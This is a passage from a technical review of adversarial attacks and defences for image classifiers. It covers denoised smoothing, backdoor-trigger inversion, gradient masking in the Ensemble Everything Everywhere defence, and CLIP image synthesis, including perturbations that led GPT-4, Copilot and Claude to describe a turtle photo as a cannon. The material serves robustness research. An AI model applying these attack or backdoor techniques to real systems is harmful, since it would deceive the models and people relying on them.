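A g with 1% of its squared length along broad patterns (s = 5) and 99% along fine ones (s = 0.05) looks like static. After it passes back through the denoiser at σ = 0.5, 99% of its squared length lies along the broad patterns.

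A good denoiser also knows about objects. In the earlier example with two templates, a with the shark and b without it, let p again be the probability of the shark given the noisy image. The attacker's gradient is

p(1 − p) [ (a − b)·g ] (a − b) / σ².

The square bracket contains a single number, so the gradient is a picture of the shark unless g is exactly perpendicular to the shark. Even a classifier with random weights would produce this picture. The classifier determines only the gradient's strength and whether the attack adds or removes the shark.

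Such a perturbation correctly describes the defended system, which responds to sharks and ignores most static, but it does not show that the classifier alone does the same.

The denoiser also means that the attacker computes the classifier's gradient g at a denoised image rather than at the noisy copy z. The denoised image looks more like a photograph, whereas an ordinary network may classify z very poorly. So g may already be more meaningful than the classifier's gradient at z, and some of what appears in the perturbation can still come from the classifier.

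*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) notes that an ideal denoiser's Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it can weaken parts of g but never reverse them. *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) measured both properties in a denoiser trained on ImageNet and reports that trained networks depart from this form. The formula therefore only approximates what a real denoiser does to a gradient.

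### Denoised smoothing

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) turned this arrangement into a certified defence. A denoiser followed by a classifier can serve as the base network, so a defender can certify an existing classifier without retraining it on noisy images. When the defender had full access to the classifier, the certificates were almost as good as those of Cohen and colleagues.

The 2020 method needed a custom denoiser. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) replaced it with an existing diffusion model. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The defender finds the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, rescales the noisy image to match that step, and runs the model once to estimate the clean image. Running all the remaining steps would take longer and let errors build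 up.

In the diffusion version, a single pass estimates E[x | z], so the covariance formula applies fairly directly. It applies less well to some of the 2020 denoisers, which were trained to preserve the classifier's answer instead of the pixels. These denoisers may also have learned something about the classifier.

Hedayatnia and colleagues added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and denoised them in one pass. The more noise they added, the more the results differed from the originals, in both pixel distance and a measure of perceived similarity. They attribute this to errors in the model's estimate of the noise. But even an ideal denoiser's results would differ from the originals, since an average of many plausible images is blurrier than any one of them. To remedy this, they trained the classifier on denoised images produced from especially harmful noise. This improved the certificates, but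 the trained classifier is no longer an ordinary network, so its perturbations are weaker evidence about ordinary networks.

### Classifiers with a planted feature

It is hard to check whether a recognisable perturbation reveals the features an ordinary classifier relies on, because nobody has a list of those features. Backdoored classifiers are a partial exception, because we know at least one feature they use. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and labelling them as a chosen class. The trained classifier then gives that class whenever the trigger appears.

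Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, attacked poisoned classifiers through a denoiser, with noise of σ = 1.0 and ℓ2 limits of 20 and 60. They chose that noise level because Kaur and colleagues had found that more noise gave better-looking images. For classifiers that distinguished pandas from aeroplanes, the perturbed panda images contained patches in the colours of the trigger. The patches were much less common when the same denoiser was placed in front of a clean classifier, so the difference must come from the classifier.

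The denoiser made the patches easier to see. Attacking the classifier directly gave only vague traces of the trigger, and averaging over noise without a denoiser gave no obvious pattern. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter also asked 15 people with a computer science background, in three groups of only five, to judge whether classifiers were backdoored. Those who used perturbations made through the denoiser were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary perturbations and 52% for saliency maps.

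In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) later found that noise averaging could work without a denoiser. They ran a targeted attack on four backdoored classifiers, starting from a single clean photograph and averaging scores over 40 noisy copies. They then added the resulting perturbation to other photographs and measured how often the original classifier, run without noise, gave the target class.

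| Trigger | Attack without noise | Noise averaging | Noise averaging with a denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon on the object | 36% | 88% | 72% |
| Coloured square, 30 by 30 pixels | 54% | 88% | 83% |
| Pattern of nine pixels | 84% | 99.5% | 92% |
| Single pixel | 85% | 99.5% | 94% |

For each photograph, they kept the best result from four noise levels and two size limits. An attack without noise has fewer settings to choose from, which may explain some of its disadvantage.

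For the two smallest triggers, the perturbations also had high-contrast pixels in the top left corner, where the backdoor's creators had put the triggers. With the nine-pixel trigger, this happened even when the attack started from a completely white or black image. The attack didn't reproduce the exact pattern, but the location couldn't have come from the noise or the starting image. This is some of the best evidence that noise averaging can reveal a feature a network already uses.

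The two studies report conflicting results for averaging without a denoiser, perhaps because their settings differed. The earlier one used a single high noise level, 16 noisy copies and untargeted attacks. Planted triggers are also unusually strong features, so even if averaging reveals them, it may not reveal the subtler features of natural classes.

Sun and Kolter also found a case in which the denoiser hid the trigger. They planted a trigger consisting of a 10 by 10 patch of Gaussian noise, and it worked on the classifier every time. With a denoiser in front, it never worked, even at σ = 0.12. Without the denoiser, the noise-averaged attack produced a dense, colourful patch in the correct corner, and the perturbations succeeded 65% of the time at a size limit of 10 and 91% at 20. The covariance formula predicts the denoiser's effect, because natural images hardly vary along a Gaussian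 noise pattern. An attacker working through a denoiser would wrongly conclude that this patch has no effect on the classifier.

### A defence with recognisable perturbations

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a three-part defence that doesn't use a separate denoiser. Adversarial perturbations against it were often easy to recognise.

1. The defence makes copies of the image at several resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across for CIFAR images). It adds noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour to each copy, enlarges them all to the same size and stacks them as one input. The researchers fine-tuned the network on such stacks.
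2. Separate linear classifiers read the network's intermediate layers, so each layer produces its own class scores. Attacks on the final layer had left most of the earlier layers' answers intact.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the layers. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. Finally, it gives each class its third-highest remaining score, so one or two fooled layers can't decide the result.

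Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a class for 400 steps to see what the multi-resolution network responded to. They show four results for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and say that people can easily recognise them. Attacks on photographs made changes that were just as easy to recognise. One turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. The same procedure produced static for an ordinary ResNet152, and suggestive patterns but no real objects for an adversarially trained network.

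They proposed that a model whose adversarial perturbations usually make sense to people will also be robust, and their measurements seemed to support this. Without adversarial training, the strongest version kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They ran AutoAttack in a setting meant for randomised defences.

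The preprocessing probably explains some of the recognisable shapes. If the defence shrinks a 32 by 32 image to 4 by 4, each value in the small copy is the average of 64 pixels, and backpropagation gives all 64 the same gradient. This mixes neighbouring pixels, as the retinal layer in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment did, and the random shifts soften the edges of the blocks. But fine-tuning on noisy copies also changed the network's weights, so we can't separate the two causes from the pictures alone.

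Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the generated images on other networks. The ordinary ResNet152 also recognised an apple and a girl generated with their network, but only the ResNet152 assigned the intended classes to images made by attacking it. The ordinary network evidently responds to recognisable apples, as one would expect of a network that can classify photographs, but that doesn't mean its own adversarial perturbations contain apples.

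### How the defence masked its gradients

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the defence's apparent robustness came from gradient masking. A defence masks its gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Weak attacks then fail, and the defence looks robust.

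Plots of the loss around an image showed large spikes and many local minima. Fixing the defence's random choices made the surface much smoother. Averaging the loss over many random choices also revealed a stable overall shape, although small spikes remained. The attacker therefore needs to average over the random choices, a method called expectation over transformation.

CrossMax caused a separate problem because it takes each class's final score from whichever layer currently ranks third, so the gradient comes mostly from that layer. A small step can change which layer ranks third, and the gradient changes with it. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by replacing CrossMax with a plain mean, attacking that version, and then testing the resulting images on the real defence. The table shows how accuracy on 100 test images from each dataset fell as they improved the attack.

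| Attack, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

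Averaging alone seems to add little in this table, but the stronger version in the next row averaged up to 100 gradients per step. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack needed many samples but did not consistently improve beyond 100.

An existing check would have shown that the evaluation was weak. The check is to retrain the classifier's last layer so that every test image is guaranteed to have a misclassified image nearby, then run the attack. A sound attack should find an error every time. The original evaluation passed in only 60% of cases.

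Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested for masking themselves by replacing the last step of CrossMax with a mean in one version of the defence. Accuracy under attack fell from 58% to 39%, and they argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. But they kept the two subtractions and the randomness, so the test could not rule out masking by those parts.

The attackers also made a mistake. The first version of their report gave the defence an accuracy near zero. But their attack ran for up to 20 rounds and applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it. They now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with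 a separate program. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack, for a larger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers. Fort also showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience chose the same ones as the model. Fort argues that such changes shouldn't count as failures of robustness, because people's answers changed as well. But two selected images and a short list of classes can't show how often attacks change people's answers. Only some of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues display are clearly interpretable.

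The recognisable pictures and the low accuracy are compatible. The pictures came from changes of up to 128/255, or from a grey image with no photograph to preserve, while the accuracy figures concern changes of at most 8/255. An attack that makes large changes can follow the broad trend of the network's scores, and because it takes hundreds of steps with fresh randomness, some of the spikes average out along the way. Small changes may still cause errors unrelated to that trend.

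Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier defence, ME-Net, which uses matrix estimation, a way of reconstructing a table of numbers from incomplete data. Its gradients were also interpretable, but it showed little robustness to adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

### Recognisable images from undefended models

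In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) generated recognisable images from models with no defence. They used CLIP models, which learn to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. An attacker can start with a blank image and change it until its embedding matches that of a chosen text. If the attacker adjusts the pixels directly, the match becomes nearly perfect, but the image looks like static.

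Direct Ascent Synthesis represents the image as a sum of components at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, all enlarged to full size, and adjusts them all at once. At each step, Fort and Whitaker averaged over 32 copies with random shifts and noise of 0.2, and over three CLIP models. After 100 steps, they had coherent pictures of volcanoes, city streets and flags.

The representation excludes no image, since the largest component alone could produce any picture, including static. Its effect is on the path the search takes. Write U_r for the operation that enlarges component r to full size. If the gradient for the pixels is g, one plain gradient step on all the components changes the image in proportion to

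( Σ U_r U_rᵀ ) g,

apart from a rescaling that keeps pixel values valid. This sum is another matrix that reshapes the gradient, as the covariance does behind a denoiser.

Suppose there are six components, 7, 14, 28, 56, 112 and 224 pixels across, and each is enlarged by copying every value into a square block. Every component contributes to a pattern that is uniform over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, so the step multiplies that pattern by 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365. The step multiplies a one-pixel checkerboard by only 1, because the checkerboard cancels within every larger block. The search therefore builds up broad shapes long before fine-grained noise.

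Fort and Lakshminarayanan had already added the techniques one at a time in a test on CLIP, using a text about the University of Cambridge. Changing the pixels with none of the techniques produced static. Adding random noise during the search produced a hint of structure, though the image was still mostly static. Adding random shifts as well brought out the shapes of buildings, and using all the resolutions produced a fully recognisable picture. This is a single example, judged by eye, but it suggests that noise averaging helped least of the three techniques for this undefended model.

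Fort and Whitaker conclude that models trained only to compare or classify images contain a good deal of knowledge about how to generate them, and that a suitable search brings it out. This is partly right, but the search also supplies some of the form. Its sum of components favours broad shapes and a natural balance of coarse and fine detail, whatever the text. The sum contains nothing about Cambridge or volcanoes, so that content must come from the models. A denoiser trained on photographs, unlike the sum, could supply content too, because it has learned about objects.

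Transfer to other models also suggests that the perturbations' content isn't specific to the attacked models. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used open CLIP models to perturb a photograph of a sea turtle towards "a cannon". At an ℓ∞ size of 30/255, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus described a cannon, while Gemini Advanced still described a turtle.

None of this shows that CLIP relies on such content when it processes an ordinary photograph. CLIP scores both static and a picture of Cambridge as matches for the same text, and the search determines which one we see. Fort and Whitaker also steered the search away from written words, which the models responded to, by giving a negative weight to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". Without it, the images tended to contain the requested content written out as words. These would have been recognisable and informative about the model, but they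 would have spoiled the pictures.

### Training a network to have aligned gradients

The failure of one defence doesn't rule out a link between recognisable gradients and robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the link by training networks to have such gradients, with no noisy or adversarial images in the training data. They added a loss term that falls as the direction of each class's gradient gets closer to that of a reference gradient.

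The simplest references pointed from the training image towards an example of the class, the class's average image or its nearest image. The best references came from a diffusion model. Each was the model's score with the class minus its score without a class, which is the ideal classifier's gradient derived earlier. The scores were computed at a medium noise level, because too much noise made the references irrelevant to the image and too little made them meaningless to people.

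On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with the diffusion references kept 55.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and 24.0% with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An ordinary network scored zero on both, and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit scored 60.8% and 19.6%. Training with the diffusion references lowered clean accuracy to 78.6%, from 93.6% for the ordinary network. As Ganz and colleagues gave the extra term more weight, the perturbations looked more like the target classes, and accuracy under the ℓ2 attack rose from 0% to 22.5%, 48.3%, 50.9% and 55.4%.

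These networks have no randomness and no CrossMax to hide their gradients. AutoAttack also includes the gradient-free Square attack, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation here. However, the result depended on the references. In a vision transformer, the simple references gave at most 15.5% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and 0.2% under the ℓ∞ attack, compared with 57.8% and 22.9% for the diffusion references.

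Recognisable gradients seem to be better evidence of robustness when the network learned them than when preprocessing produces them. Ganz and colleagues forced the network's own weights to produce the aligned gradients, which probably flattened its response in other directions. But a denoiser can align the gradient of any classifier, even one with random weights.

### Tests that separate the defence from the model

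The most direct test replaces the classifier's trained weights with random ones and changes nothing else. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some saliency methods gave almost the same map with random weights. With a denoiser in front of a random classifier, perturbations might still look like objects. But the classifier has no information about which output means "tiger", so perturbations targeting that output would look like tigers no more often than chance. Comparing these perturbations with those from the trained classifier would show how much of the form comes from the denoiser and how much of the class content comes from the classifier.

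Nobody appears to have published this test for noise-averaged perturbations. The closest result is a comparison by Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, who kept the denoiser and replaced a backdoored classifier with a clean one.

Another test is to give every attack the same number of gradients. An average over 2,000 noisy copies may look cleaner than a single gradient because it combines more information. Wu and colleagues matched the number of gradients, but only to measure transfer. Menn and colleagues did not match it in their control without noise.

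Researchers can also vary the attacker's σ while keeping the network fixed. A shape that appears over a wide range of noise levels is less likely to result from one setting. Menn and Lee did this with a single ordinary network, but Kaur and colleagues also changed the training noise. Sun and Kolter used four noise levels but showed the most successful results.

A perturbation computed through a defence can be tested on the classifier without the defence. If the classifier does not respond to it, the pattern comes from the defence. A response is harder to interpret, because any competent classifier will recognise a clear image of a shark, whether the image came from the classifier or the defence. Sun and Kolter ran this test with planted triggers, where a response is more informative because a clean classifier has no reason to respond to a trigger. For natural classes, the evidence from Fort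 and Lakshminarayanan's defence consists of two examples, the apple and the girl.

Finally, people who don't know the target can choose what they see from a long list that includes "nothing". They should see perturbations from the trained classifier, the randomised one and an attack without noise, at the same size and in random order. Menn and colleagues' naming test didn't include these comparisons, and it was about the class already in the photograph. For denoised smoothing and Direct Ascent Synthesis, the published judgements of natural content come from the researchers or from other AI models.
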